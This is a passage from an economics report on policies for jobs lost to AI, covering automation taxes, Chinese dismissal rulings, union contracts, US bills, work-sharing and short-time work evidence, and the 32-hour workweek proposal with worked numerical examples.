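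No government seems close to adopting a tax on each automated task. Dizikes reported in 2022 that South Korea had reduced its incentives for firms to install robots, and that EU policymakers had considered a robot tax but not enacted one.

### A firm that stops hiring

All these difficulties arise at once when a firm replaces people without dismissing any. Suppose an accounting practice has 200 staff, and normally replaces the tenth of them who leave each year. It then buys AI bookkeeping software and stops hiring, but dismisses no one. Three years later it has about 146 staff and as many clients as before, so 54 jobs are gone.

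Reduced hiring may be the usual way AI removes jobs at present, since the payroll studies found that young people's employment fell because firms hired fewer of them. A rule about dismissals doesn't apply when a firm decides not to hire. The firm gives no notice and pays no severance, and nobody has a legal claim against it, because the people it would have hired don't know who they are.

An automation tax should apply, because tasks have moved from people to a machine. If each job counts as one task, as in the model, and average pay is $50,000, the practice would owe 54 × $15,000, or $810,000 a year. To collect it, the tax office would have to show that the practice would otherwise have filled those 54 posts. The steady number of clients is good evidence that it would have. But if the practice had kept all 200 staff and used the software to double its clients, its payroll records would show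 no change, even though it might otherwise have hired 200 more people.

A new competitor could open with 50 people and the same software, without ever having moved a task from a worker to a machine. If the tax office exempted it for that reason, it could charge less than the older practice and take its clients. The jobs would disappear anyway, and the tax would mostly have changed which firm survived.

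### Dismissal law in China and France

Chinese courts have ruled in several cases that replacing a worker with AI did not justify dismissal. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract if a major change in "objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to carry out and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. Companies have argued that the arrival of AI is such a change.

In one case, a Guangzhou employer abolished the post of a graphic designer surnamed Wei after more than three years, saying AI could do the work. A district court found the dismissal unlawful and the city's intermediate court upheld the ruling, according to Chinese state radio's news site (央广网's *公司以“AI替岗”裁员，法官详解为何解雇违法* (2026)). The company had created a new design job at the same time, so it still needed designers. It could not prove that it had offered Wei that job, and its only documented talks were about severance.

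The judge, Chen Shiyuan, accepted that some dismissals of this kind could be lawful. AI counts as a major change only if its effect on a particular job was irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control. Even then, the employer must first negotiate about other work. The court also considers whether training or a transfer could have kept the person employed.

Le Recul's *En Chine, licencier un salarié remplacé par l'IA est illégal*, an article on a French website about AI, describes similar rulings in Beijing and Hangzhou, where a court awarded a worker 260,000 yuan. The title says that dismissing a worker replaced by AI is illegal in China, which goes further than the Guangzhou judge did. French law lists technological change as a valid economic reason for dismissal, whereas the Chinese courts treated adopting AI as the company's own choice and therefore its own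 risk.

In the Guangzhou case, the company had already paid Wei about 33,000 yuan in severance and another 8,000 in place of notice, which is normally a month's pay. The court added only about 35,000 yuan, a little over four months' pay. A firm whose AI costs very little would save that much in wages in less than half a year. The tax in the seven-firm example is slightly smaller, at 3.6 months' pay, but the firm would owe it every year if the model's single period is a year.

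The duty to offer training or another job may therefore matter more than the compensation. It can keep a worker's income close to its old level, which reduces the harm to the worker and to the businesses where the worker shops. But it protects only people who already have a contract.

It is uncertain how long the rulings will shape practice. *Surge in AI-related court cases* (Zhang, 2026) reported in June that the growing number of cases had led to calls for clearer law, and that China's cabinet was working on comprehensive AI legislation. *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (Pak, 2026) notes that the country's top leaders are pushing AI adoption while the economy is sluggish.

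### Union contracts

A union can negotiate limits that no law requires. Dockworkers on America's east and Gulf coasts have a contract until 2030 that bars fully automated terminals and equipment. The contract protects the jobs as well as the current workers, so an employer cannot get around it by waiting for those workers to retire.

Las Vegas hotel and casino workers agreed to contracts in 2023 that provide $2,000 in severance for each year of service if technology eliminates their jobs. Someone with ten years' service would get $20,000, but a hotel that left a job unfilled after a resignation would owe nothing.

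Both groups work for employers that cannot easily move. A port that bans automation may become slower and more expensive, but much of its cargo will still have to pass through it. A call centre whose union won the same ban could lose its work to another country. Unions also represent only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States, and few of those workers are in the offices where AI is most useful.

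### American laws and bills

American states have so far mostly required employers to disclose AI's part in job cuts, without restricting the cuts. California's SB 951, which the governor signed in September 2026, will require employers from July 2027 to say when AI is responsible for mass layoffs, relocations or terminations (Giella 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). The state will also publish a quarterly summary of jobs lost to technology and study AI's effect on hiring. Connecticut has required employers' layoff notices to cover AI since October.

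People can easily confuse SB 951 with another new Californian law, described in *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* (Dent, 2026). That law concerns who decides to dismiss someone. It does not ban replacing people, so a manager can still decide to dismiss a whole department and give its work to AI.

Under two state bills, employers would report more about how AI affects jobs. New York's legislature passed one in June 2026 that would make businesses with more than 50 employees report every year on how AI affects their hiring (Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). Giella's December account of state rules mentions only New York's existing layoff form, so the bill may not have become law. In New Jersey, a senator has proposed that companies report AI job cuts and receive rewards for retraining (Bergeron, *Zwicker pitches AI jobs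 bill*, 2026). The state already requires large employers to pay workers a week's wages per year of service in a mass layoff, whatever the cause.

Proposals in Congress go further, but none has become law. On 7 August 2026, Representative Greg Casar and two other Democrats introduced a bill to protect workers from mass unemployment caused by AI (Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). It would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write. The revenue would pay for work in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026).

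Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would make the companies that benefit most from AI pay into a trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities (Kelly, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026). A bill from Senator Ron Wyden would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped (CBS News, *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, 2026). That would help people who lose a job, but unemployment benefits normally require a work history, so a graduate who has never been hired would get little from it.

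A House version of the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would make large employers report how AI affects jobs, was introduced in June, according to Giella. These bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on layoffs | Effect on reduced hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese dismissal rulings | Courts have applied them | Add cost and a duty to offer other work | None |
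| Dockworkers' automation ban | In force until 2030 | Prevents some | Prevents some |
| Las Vegas severance clauses | Agreed in 2023 | Add cost | None |
| California SB 951 | Signed, starts July 2027 | Notice | State study only |
| Connecticut notice rule | In force | Disclosure | None |
| New York hiring reports | Passed by the legislature | Depends on the report's contents | Annual report |
| Job Impacts Clarity Act | Bill in Congress | Quarterly report | Quarterly report |
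| Casar's token tax | Bill in Congress | Makes AI dearer | Makes AI dearer |
| Kelly's trust fund | Bill in Congress | Support for workers | Support for jobseekers |
| Wyden's benefit extension | Bill in Congress | Longer benefits | Little |

Of the government measures in the table, only the token tax would give the accounting practice a reason to keep hiring. But the tax would depend on the amount of text, not on how much work the AI replaces. An AI model may settle an insurance claim in a short exchange that replaces half an hour of a person's work, while a scientist may use millions of tokens without replacing anyone.

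A token tax would also have to be very high to change many hiring decisions. If an AI service costs $15,000 and replaces a worker paid $50,000, a 10% tax adds $1,500, and the firm still saves $33,500. The tax would raise money to help people who could not find work, but most firms that wanted to stop hiring would still do so.

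## Work-sharing and whether shorter hours save jobs

Taxes and dismissal rules are meant to limit how much work firms hand to machines. Work-sharing instead lets firms use fewer hours of human work, but divides those hours among more people. Keynes had this in mind when he suggested a fifteen-hour week. Whether work-sharing saves jobs depends largely on who pays for the hours that people no longer work.

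### Eighty people or a hundred

Suppose a firm employs 100 people for 40 hours a week at $25 an hour. It starts paying $5,000 a week for an AI service that does a fifth of the work, so it needs 3,200 staff hours a week instead of 4,000. It can keep 80 people at 40 hours, or all 100 at 32.

| | People | Hours each | Weekly pay | Hourly pay | Payroll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 40 | $1,000 | $25.00 | $100,000 |
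| Layoffs | 80 | 40 | $1,000 | $25.00 | $80,000 |
| Shorter week, same hourly pay | 100 | 32 | $800 | $25.00 | $80,000 |
| Shorter week, same weekly pay | 100 | 32 | $1,000 | $31.25 | $100,000 |

If hourly pay stays the same, the firm's weekly payroll falls by $20,000, to $80,000, whether it lays off 20 people or cuts all 100 workers' hours by a fifth. Work-sharing therefore spreads the lost income across all 100 workers without restoring it. Local shops may lose slightly less business, since a household that loses a fifth of its pay can draw on savings for a while, but most of the drop in spending remains.

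Over several years, work-sharing can reduce workers' total income more than layoffs would. If the 20 dismissed people eventually found jobs at 75% of their old pay, as in the Pennsylvania study of displaced workers, together they would be losing $5,000 a week. The 100 people on short hours would still be losing $20,000 a week, though each would have an extra day off. So work-sharing protects incomes best when the people it keeps in work would otherwise be unemployed for a long time.

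If weekly pay stays the same, nobody loses income, but the firm saves nothing on wages, and the AI service raises its costs to $105,000 a week. A law requiring every firm to do this would discourage much automation, as a very high automation tax would. A firm that did it voluntarily would have to compete with rivals that kept only 80 people and had costs of $85,000, or 19% less. Competition can also lead to longer hours. IZA World of Labor's *Employment effects of longer working hours* notes that extending the standard week can protect jobs at firms under competitive pressure.

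### Costs and skills that do not divide

Even at the same hourly pay, 100 people on short hours usually cost more than 80 on full hours. Some costs depend on the number of employees and not on how long they work, such as training, equipment and, in the United States, health insurance. If hourly pay is w, these fixed costs are f per person each week, and everyone works h hours, then an hour of work costs the firm

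w + f/h

If each employee earns $25 an hour and adds $150 a week in fixed costs, an hour of work costs the firm $28.75 in a 40-hour week and $29.69 in a 32-hour week. Employing 100 people for 32 hours instead of 80 people for 40 hours would cost $3,000 a week more for the same 3,200 hours. To offset this, the 100 employees would have to accept about $770 a week instead of $800.

Fixed costs per employee can also make a shorter standard week lead to more overtime. Lopes and Tondini (2022) explain this in *Firm-Level Effects of Reductions in Working Hours*, using a 1988 model by the economists Lars Calmfors and Michael Hoel. Suppose the wage is $25 an hour, fixed costs are $240 a week per person, and overtime pays 25% extra, or $31.25 an hour. Under a 40-hour week, a new employee costs $31.00 an hour, which is less than overtime, so a firm with more work to do will hire someone. If the government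 cuts the standard week to 32 hours, a new employee costs $32.50 an hour, and the firm saves money by giving its existing staff overtime instead of hiring.

Work is harder to share when employees have different skills. The example so far assumes that all 100 people can do one another's work, and that AI takes a fifth of everybody's job, which rarely happens. Suppose 25 of them answer customers' questions and the other 75 are engineers, salespeople and drivers. AI now does 800 of the 1,000 weekly hours of customer service and none of the other work. If everyone goes down to 32 hours, the customer service staff have 600 idle hours a week between them, and the firm is 600 hours short of engineers, salespeople and drivers. To share the work, it would have to retrain most of the customer service staff for those jobs.

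Roger Wessman raises this objection in MustRead's *32 tunnin työviikko?* (2026), a Finnish article about a 32-hour week. He argues that AI's effect on the need for labour varies so much between occupations that shorter hours do little to help the labour market adjust.

### When governments and unions cut the standard week

Several governments have shortened the standard week, the number of hours after which employers must pay overtime, partly in the hope of creating jobs. The table lists the cases economists have studied most closely.

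| Reform | Cut in standard week | Weekly or monthly pay | Effect on employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1982 | 40 to 39 hours | Mostly unchanged | More people lost their jobs, net effect uncertain |
| West Germany, from 1985 | Varied by industry | Unchanged | Small gain by 1989, possible loss by 1994 |
| Portugal, 1996–98 | 44 to 40 hours | Unchanged | About 2% lower at affected firms |
| Quebec, 1997–2000 | 44 to 40 hours | Adjusted to shorter hours | No increase |
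| France, 2000–02 | 39 to 35 hours | Unchanged | None with payroll tax cuts, a 4% fall without them |

France's 1982 cut in the workweek from 40 to 39 hours is a useful experiment because it came so suddenly. President François Mitterrand overrode his prime minister, who wanted to give employers and unions until later in the year to negotiate. Employers had to keep monthly pay the same for existing staff on the minimum wage, and over 90% of all workers kept the same monthly pay. Crépon and Kramarz (2000), in *Employed 40 Hours or Not-Employed 39*, compared people who were working 40 hours in March 1981 with people who already worked 36 to 39. A year later, 6.2% of the first group no longer had a job, compared with 3.2% of the second.

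After adjusting for differences between the groups, Crépon and Kramarz estimate that an extra 2% to 4% of the affected workers lost their jobs. The comparison group was small, since only 3.5% of the 4,448 people in the sample already worked the shorter week. But a separate comparison gave a similar result. Workers at firms that had not yet cut hours by April 1982 were more likely to lose their jobs over the next two years than workers at firms that had.

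These figures count the people who lost jobs, not the number of jobs that disappeared. The law protected the monthly pay of existing minimum-wage staff, but firms could pay new recruits for only 39 hours, so they had a reason to replace people: each new recruit saved them about 100 francs a month. Crépon and Kramarz estimated that low-wage workers' chance of losing their jobs rose by about 8 percentage points, but that low-wage employment fell by only about 2%, because French firms that shrink typically hire three people for every four who leave.

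The data on Portugal's reform cover hiring as well as departures, so they show how total employment at each firm changed. *Firm-Level Effects of Reductions in Working Hours* (Asai, Lopes and Tondini, 2024) compares firms that had at least one employee above the new 40-hour limit with firms that had none. The affected firms cut the average week by about 2.5 hours, or 6%, and since they could not reduce monthly salaries, hourly pay rose by 6%. Their sales fell by 4% and employment by about 2%. Portuguese law made dismissals difficult, and the firms dismissed hardly anyone but hired fewer people.

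*How a reduction of standard working hours affects employment dynamics* (2010) found instead that the Portuguese reform raised employment, because fewer jobs disappeared. An earlier version of Lopes and Tondini's paper found a fall in employment of less than 1%, too small to distinguish from chance. Their 2024 version is probably more reliable than either, because it leaves out firms that unions had probably already persuaded to shorten the week, which would have made the reform's effect harder to measure.

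### France's 35-hour week

France's second attempt was much larger. In 1998 the government announced that the standard week would fall from 39 hours to 35, starting in 2000 for firms with at least 20 workers and in 2002 for smaller ones. Paying workers the same for four fewer hours raises their hourly pay by 11.4%. To offset some of this cost, the government cut payroll taxes on low-wage workers at firms that signed an agreement to shorten their week.

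*The Effects of a Shorter Workweek on Employment, Output, and Productivity* (Carry, Montialoux and colleagues, 2026) uses the two start dates to compare firms that had 22 to 48 employees in 1997 with firms that had 10 to 18. By 2001 the reform had reduced the total hours worked at the larger firms by 6% relative to the smaller ones, but it had not changed the number of jobs.

This result combines the opposite effects of a shorter standard week and a tax cut on low wages. To separate them, Carry and colleagues used the fact that the shorter week barely affects firms with mostly part-time staff, while the tax cut does little for firms with mostly well-paid staff. They estimate that the law's shorter week alone would have reduced employment by 4%, mainly among less skilled workers, and that the tax cuts offset the whole loss. Before counting any savings on benefits, the tax cuts cost 63% of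 a year's wages for each job they saved, which would be $31,500 for a job paying $50,000 a year.

Earlier studies of the 35-hour week are consistent with this. *The 35-hour workweek in France* (Estevão and Sá, 2008) also compared large and small firms and found no effect on total employment, although turnover rose as firms shed workers who had become more expensive. A 2004 study found job gains at the firms that switched early but attributed them to lower labour costs, according to Lopes and Tondini.

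Chemin and Wasmer (2009), in *Using Alsace-Moselle Local Laws to Build a Difference-in-Differences Estimation Strategy*, compared Alsace-Moselle, on the German border, with the rest of France. Workers in Alsace-Moselle had two extra public holidays, which employers at first counted towards the reduction in hours. The cut there was therefore about a tenth smaller than elsewhere, yet employment followed the same path. This is weak evidence that shorter hours have no effect on employment. If the full cut changed employment by 4%, the two areas would differ by only 0.4%, which would be very hard to detect.

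### Negotiated cuts, and a case where pay adjusted

Employers and unions may manage shorter hours better than a legislature can, since they know which firms can afford them. Some Portuguese firms had cut their hours through collective agreements before the 1996 law. Asai and colleagues found that hourly pay rose at these firms too, but hourly productivity rose just as much and employment did not fall. They think the firms that agreed early were mostly the ones for which shorter hours cost least. Forcing the remaining firms to follow would not have the same result.

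The evidence from Germany is less encouraging. From 1985 West German unions negotiated shorter weeks industry by industry, and the economist Jennifer Hunt compared industries that made larger and smaller cuts. *The Response of Wages and Actual Hours Worked* (Hunt 1996) found that hourly pay rose by 2–3% for each hour taken off the week, enough to keep monthly earnings from falling. An early version of *Has Work-Sharing Worked in Germany?*, which covered 1984 to 1989, found that each one-hour cut raised employment by 0.3–0.7%. When a 40-hour week is cut by an hour, employment must rise by about 2.6% to replace all the lost hours, so firms replaced at most about a quarter of them. The published version (Hunt 1999) followed industries until 1994 and concluded that work-sharing may have reduced employment.

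In almost all these cases, workers kept their weekly pay, so the cases fall under the last row of the firm's table, not the row where hourly pay stays the same. The exception is Quebec, where monthly pay adjusted when the province cut its standard week from 44 hours to 40, as Lopes and Tondini describe. But a 2007 study by the economist Mikal Skuterud found no rise in employment there. Fixed costs, overtime and skills that firms could not easily replace could each explain why. This is evidence from only one province, but it suggests that keeping hourly pay from rising is not enough to make work-sharing succeed.

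Batut, Garnero and Tondini (2022), in *The Employment Effects of Working Time Reductions*, estimated the average employment effect of working-time reforms in Portugal, Italy, France, Belgium and Slovenia. They compared industries where many people worked longer than the new limit with industries in the same country where few did. Relative to the less affected industries, hours per worker fell by about 1.3% in the more affected ones, and employment fell by an estimated 2.3%. The employment estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the researchers could rule out full work-sharing, in which firms would have spread the same total hours over about 1.3% more workers.

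Batut and colleagues caution that Europe was growing strongly in those years, so firms may have absorbed the higher costs more easily than they would in a slump. Their method also compares industries with one another, so it would miss any effect the reforms had on a whole country's economy. But the result casts doubt on the idea that cutting everyone's hours reliably creates jobs.

### Short-time work

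Under short-time work, the government pays part of the wages that people lose when their firm temporarily cuts their hours. This policy is narrower than shortening the week for everyone, and it has a better record of saving jobs.

Suppose the firm needs only 3,200 hours a week this year because customers have cut back, and it expects them to return next year. If it dismisses 20 people, it will soon have to recruit and train 20 others. If it shortens everyone's hours instead, Germany's scheme, *Kurzarbeit*, would replace 60% of lost take-home pay, or 67% for parents. Ignoring tax, each of the 100 employees would earn $800 and receive another $120 at the 60% rate, so the scheme would cost $12,000 a week. German unemployment benefit pays the same percentages, so supporting 20 dismissed people would also cost $12,000 a week. For the same money, the firm keeps its trained staff and nobody has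 to look for work.

This comparison assumes that the firm would have dismissed 20 people. If it would have dismissed only five and kept paying the other 15 despite having too little work for them, the government spends $12,000 a week to protect five jobs that together pay $5,000. Most of the subsidy then goes to hours that the firm would have paid for anyway.

Cahuc, Kramarz and Nevoux (2021), in *The Heterogeneous Impact of Short-Time Work*, found that short-time work in France during the 2008–09 recession saved jobs at firms whose revenue had fallen sharply, but reduced hours without saving jobs at firms in less trouble. Overall, it cost little per job saved compared with other employment policies, because firms in real difficulty made enough use of it.

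Germany became the model for other countries after that recession, when its output fell by about 5% but unemployment barely rose. *Does Short-Time Work Save Jobs?* (Balleer, Gehrke and colleagues, 2016) found that Germany's short-time work scheme saved jobs through its standing rules, which let firms use it automatically when business was bad. Changes the government made to the scheme during the crisis had no such effect. The scheme was also not the only reason unemployment stayed low, since many firms could cut hours by letting employees use up overtime they had saved in earlier years.

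Giupponi and Landais (2023), in *Subsidizing Labour Hoarding in Recessions*, measured the effect of Italy's subsidy scheme for shorter hours using differences in which firms were eligible. The scheme reduced hours and kept substantially more people employed while the subsidy lasted. But the firms that used it tended to be less productive, and when the downturn persisted, it gave workers little lasting protection. It also held back hiring at more productive firms nearby, because some of the workers they might have recruited stayed in their existing jobs.

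The United States has a similar policy that few employers use. In roughly half the states, someone whose firm cuts their hours by 20% can receive 20% of a week's unemployment benefit. Even in the 2008–09 recession, people on these programmes were a small fraction of those claiming benefits. Many employers do not know that the programmes exist, and dismissing people is easier in the United States than in most of Europe. The government would therefore have to persuade more firms to use short-time work before it could save many American jobs.

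### A fall in demand that does not pass

Short-time work makes sense when the lost hours will come back. If a firm's customers return after a recession, the workers it kept on short hours return to full-time work and the subsidy ends. If AI has taken over the work, the hours do not come back, so the government would have to keep paying or the firm would dismiss the same people a year or two later, when they were older and their skills further out of date. Meanwhile, as in Italy, other employers would find it harder to hire them.

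In practice, a government may be unable to tell these cases apart. Goldman Sachs's economists expect firms to put off much of their AI reorganisation until a recession. A firm applying for short-time work then could truthfully say that its sales had fallen. Even the firm might not know how many of the jobs would still exist after the recovery.

Permanent cuts in the standard week have a different weakness. They keep weekly pay the same, so each hour of human work costs more and firms have another reason to automate. An AI service that charges $28 for an hour's worth of work is not worth buying when a person costs $25 an hour, but it is if a shorter week raises that cost to $31.25. Asai and colleagues found that when Portugal shortened its standard week, employment fell more in industries that already relied heavily on machinery, which hints that firms were replacing people with equipment.

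Both policies also do little for people without jobs. So far, AI has probably kept young people from being hired more often than it has put older people out of work. A firm with 100 people on short hours has no reason to recruit a graduate, because it can give any extra work to its own staff first. A shorter standard week could in theory create openings for newcomers, but in Portugal firms responded by cutting hiring.

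### Buying time

Supporters of work-sharing can accept all this and still say that it helps a firm shrink without dismissing anyone. Suppose a tenth of the firm's employees leave each year and it does not replace them. After one year it has 90 people, who need to work about 35.6 hours each to supply 3,200 hours. After two years it has 81, who need to work 39.5 hours each, close to a full working week.

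If workers leave at a steady pace and the government replaces 60% of the lost pay, this costs about $640,000 over the two years, or $32,000 for each of the 20 dismissals it prevents. The government would have spent part of that money on unemployment benefits anyway. $32,000 is a lot to spend on someone who would quickly have found a similar job, but not on someone who would have lost $13,000 a year, a quarter of their pay, for the next decade.

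The slower pace can also help with retraining. Someone on a four-day week has about 400 extra free hours a year, enough for a serious course. Even if work-sharing prevented no displacement, having thousands of firms shed workers gradually would shorten the queues for retraining that Levy Yeyati models, and fewer people would give up and leave the labour force.

Germany already has policies along these lines. When a reorganisation permanently eliminates jobs, a special form of short-time work can support affected staff for up to a year while they train and look for other work. In 2024 it also introduced a benefit for people who retrain to stay with an employer whose work is changing. These policies suit AI's effects on jobs better than ordinary short-time work does, because they do not depend on the old job coming back.

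But with natural turnover, the employees who leave first are often those who can most easily find another job, and they may be the engineers the firm still needs. Even when turnover works perfectly, the firm ends up with 20 fewer jobs. Its current staff are safe, but the loss falls on the people it would have hired.

### When sharing work would save jobs

Work-sharing can save jobs even if the amount of work isn't fixed. The number of people a firm employs is its total hours divided by the hours each person works, so if everyone's week gets a fifth shorter, employment rises as long as total hours fall by less than a fifth. Critics often dismiss work-sharing as an example of the lump-of-labour fallacy, but only some arguments for it assume that the amount of work is fixed.

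The more the cost of an hour of work rises, the more total hours fall. In Portugal, a 1% rise in hourly pay reduced total hours by about 1.5%. Suppose the firm with fixed costs of $150 per person responds in the same way.

- If hourly pay stays the same, an hour of work costs 3.3% more at 32 hours than at 40. The firm cuts its total from 3,200 hours to about 3,050, which is enough for 95 people, compared with 80 after layoffs.
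- If weekly pay stays the same, an hour costs 25% more. Total hours fall to about 2,290, enough for only 72 people, so work-sharing leaves fewer jobs than layoffs would have.

The total amount of work shrinks in both cases. These figures are rough because they extrapolate from the response to a 6% pay rise to much larger changes, and Quebec's experience suggests that the first result may be too hopeful. Still, they suggest that work-sharing can save jobs only if workers accept most of the loss in weekly pay or the government makes it up. The government can also attach conditions to its support. According to *Working time regulation in France from 1996 to 2012*, France's Robien law of 1996 gave firms very large subsidies for cutting hours, but only if they created jobs in proportion.

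The firm must also be unable to fill the gap with overtime or more AI, and the people whose jobs are at risk must be able to do the remaining work. These conditions are most likely to hold where many people do the same job and AI takes over a similar part of each person's work. They fit the insurer's claims handlers well, because AI took over the same tasks in every claim and any handler can do the rest. They fit poorly at a company that has automated its call centre but still needs all its drivers, because the call centre staff may not be able to do the driving.

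For shorter hours to raise employment across a whole country, there also have to be people who want work and cannot find it. When unemployment is high, hours that one person gives up can go to someone who would otherwise have none. But American unemployment is now low. If everyone worked a fifth less, there would be far too few unemployed people to take over the hours, and the main effect would be lower output.

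## A shorter week at full pay

Some supporters of a shorter week do not expect it to save jobs. They think that when people produce more per hour, they should be able to take their share of the gain as time off without losing pay. Low unemployment does not weaken this argument, because its aim is for people with jobs to work less.

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Mark Takano reintroduced a bill to cut the standard work week from 40 hours to 32 at the same weekly pay. The cost to employers would depend on how much more workers produced per hour.

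### The break-even condition

Suppose a claims handler earns $1,000 for a 40-hour week and settles 40 claims, so each claim costs the insurer $25 in pay. If the handler works 32 hours for the same $1,000, a claim still costs $25 only if the handler still settles 40 of them, or 1.25 an hour instead of one. Output per hour therefore has to rise by 25%. For any cut from H hours to h, the required rise is

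H/h − 1

Some employers have shortened the week without cutting pay by removing wasted time. ZNetwork describes how the business owner Andrew Barnes offered his staff a 32-hour week at full pay if they completed as much work as before. They did, so the change cost the firm nothing. According to *AI will not give you Fridays off* (Schawbel, 2026), Microsoft Japan reported a 40% rise in productivity after it moved to a four-day week and limited meetings to 30 minutes and five people. That is more than enough to make up for the lost day, but the trial lasted only a month.

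Barnes's staff made up for the lost hours themselves in return for the day off, so he gave up nothing he would otherwise have had. With AI, the gain comes from software the employer pays for, and the employer could keep that gain. At the 100-person firm described earlier, the AI raised costs by 5% under a 32-hour week at full pay, so output per hour would have to rise by about 31% for the firm to break even. Dismissing 20 people instead would save it $15,000 a week. Even if a shorter week left the firm no worse off than before, it would still forgo those savings.

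### The Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act

The bill would lower the number of weekly hours after which employers owe overtime. *Bernie Sanders Reintroduces Bill to Make 32-Hour Workweek New Federal Standard* (Walker, 2026) reports that the limit would fall by two hours a year until it reached 32. The 2024 version, the U.S. Senate's *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act*, would first lower the limit to 38 hours, at least 180 days after the bill becomes law. Employers would owe time and a half for work beyond the weekly limit or eight hours in a day, and double pay for work beyond 12 hours in a day.

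Employers could still ask for 40 hours, but someone who earns $1,000 for 32 hours earns $31.25 an hour, so eight hours of overtime at time and a half would cost $375. A 40-hour week would then cost 37.5% more than it does now.

The bill forbids employers from reducing "the total workweek compensation rate" because of the new limit. In *Could Canadians handle a 32-hour workweek?* (Lev, 2026), management scholar Nita Chhinzer still expects hourly workers to lose weekly pay. The clause seems designed to prevent this, but an employer could say that it shortened someone's shifts because business was slow. New recruits may also lack protection, since they have no earlier pay to reduce. France's 1982 reform let firms pay newcomers less, and some firms replaced existing staff with them.

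The bill is unlikely to pass. Republicans control both chambers, and members have introduced it in some form four times since 2021 without getting it past committee, according to *32-hour workweek bill revives an old benefits eligibility question* (Rosanes, 2026). Republican senator Bill Cassidy said in 2024 that the proposal would "destroy some employers". It will probably lapse in early January along with the other bills before Congress, as the 2023 House version did two years earlier.

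### Whether productivity has already paid for it

The sponsors of the 32-hour workweek bill argue that workers have already earned a shorter week. American productivity has risen by 93.2% since 1979 and wages by only 33.7%, according to the Office of Rep. Mark Takano's *Rep. Takano, Sen. Sanders Reintroduce 32 Hour Workweek Act* (2026). Sanders adds that the gains from AI should not go only to "a handful of billionaires and corporate CEOs". The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, supports the bill.

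Workers also cannot count on their hours falling automatically as the economy grows. Researchers writing for the IMF (2026) found no evidence in a new global dataset that people of prime working age work fewer hours as countries develop. Regulation and income support affect their hours, which supports the sponsors' view that shortening the week would take a law.

But employers would need new productivity growth to cover the cost, because past gains are already part of the output they get for today's wages. The figure from Takano's office works out at about 1.4% a year. The table shows how long growth at that pace would take to cover each step, if workers took all of it as time off.

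| Weekly limit | Earliest start after enactment | Rise in output per hour needed | Years needed at 1.4% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 hours | 6 months | 5.3% | 4 |
| 36 hours | 1.5 years | 11.1% | 8 |
| 34 hours | 2.5 years | 17.6% | 12 |
| 32 hours | 3.5 years | 25.0% | 16 |

Productivity would have to grow by between 6% and 7% a year to keep up with the bill. Employers could also recover part of the cost by withholding raises, which the bill does not forbid. At the current 3% a year, hourly pay would rise by about 11% in three and a half years without the law. A firm that froze weekly pay for that long would therefore pay about 13% more per hour than it would have without the law, instead of 25% more. Workers would be paying for much of their time off, because inflation would reduce what their frozen pay could buy.

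AI may speed up productivity growth. Juliet Schor, a sociologist at Boston College who studies the four-day week, estimated that AI could let 35 million Americans, 28% of the workforce, move to a 32-hour week within a decade (Sataua, 2026, *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers*). Even this estimate leaves out most workers, and a decade is more than twice as long as the bill allows.

Economists who think people work too much may still favour a week longer than 32 hours. In *Should Friday be the New Saturday?*, Jarosch, Pilossoph and Swaminathan (2025) estimated that the best limit for Germany would be 37 hours a week, which would bring a benefit worth 0.6–1.2% of GDP. They measured how long people wanted to work at their current hourly wage, so weekly pay would fall with hours. People would presumably want more time off at full pay, but someone else would then have to bear the cost.

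### Jobs where presence is the service

Some jobs consist largely of being present. A hospital ward that always needs two nurses on duty has 336 hours a week to cover, which takes the equivalent of 8.4 nurses working 40 hours or 10.5 working 32. AI may shorten the nurses' paperwork, but it doesn't reduce the number who must be on duty, so moving from 40 hours to 32 at full pay raises the ward's wage bill by 25%. The same increase applies to bus drivers, security guards and many carers.

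In these jobs a shorter week would create work if employers could find the people. Critics quoted in *Senate bill aims to reduce work week to 32 hours* (Briscoe, 2026) warn that the bill would cause severe staff shortages and higher prices. The daily overtime rule would also raise hospitals' costs. A nurse who works three 12-hour shifts would earn overtime for the last four hours of each, even though the week totals only 36 hours.

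Supporters can reply that hospitals already bear such costs. When pay rises elsewhere, a hospital has to raise its nurses' pay to keep them, even if each nurse looks after no more patients than before. Extra time off is a similar cost. But a 25% increase within four years would be much faster than hospitals are used to, and patients or taxpayers would have to pay for it.

### Four-day-week trials

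*Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers’ Well-Being*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2025, is the largest study of the four-day week. Fan, Schor and colleagues surveyed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six English-speaking countries. The organisations restructured their work to make it more efficient, then tried a four-day week at full pay for six months. The Jerusalem Post reported that burnout fell from 2.83 to 2.38 on a scale of 1 to 5, and job satisfaction rose from 7.07 to 7.59 on a scale of 0 to 10.

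Fan told Scientific American that she had worried people would become more stressed by rushing to fit five days' work into four, but that their stress fell. People who cut their week by eight hours or more improved most. The average cut was only five hours, however, according to Particle.news' *Global Four-Day Workweek Trial Yields Major Well-Being Gains and Firm Adoption*. If participants started at about 40 hours, they needed to produce only 14% more per hour to keep their output the same, so the average participant did not test the 25% increase that a 32-hour week requires.

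Nature Human Behaviour at first rejected the paper. The reviewers' main objection, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*, was that the study had no control group, so well-being might have improved for some other reason, such as the time of year. The published version compares the results with those of about 290 employees at 12 companies that kept their usual week, HealthDay reports. This helps, but the companies were not assigned to the two groups at random.

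The reviewers also pointed out that the firms had volunteered. Firms that are doing well may be more likely to volunteer, and they can afford to hire extra people to cover the missing hours. If they did, steady output would not mean that anyone had become more productive. One reviewer doubted that "working smarter" could make up for eight lost hours, especially in health care. Employees also had a reason to answer favourably, since they probably wanted to keep the extra day off.

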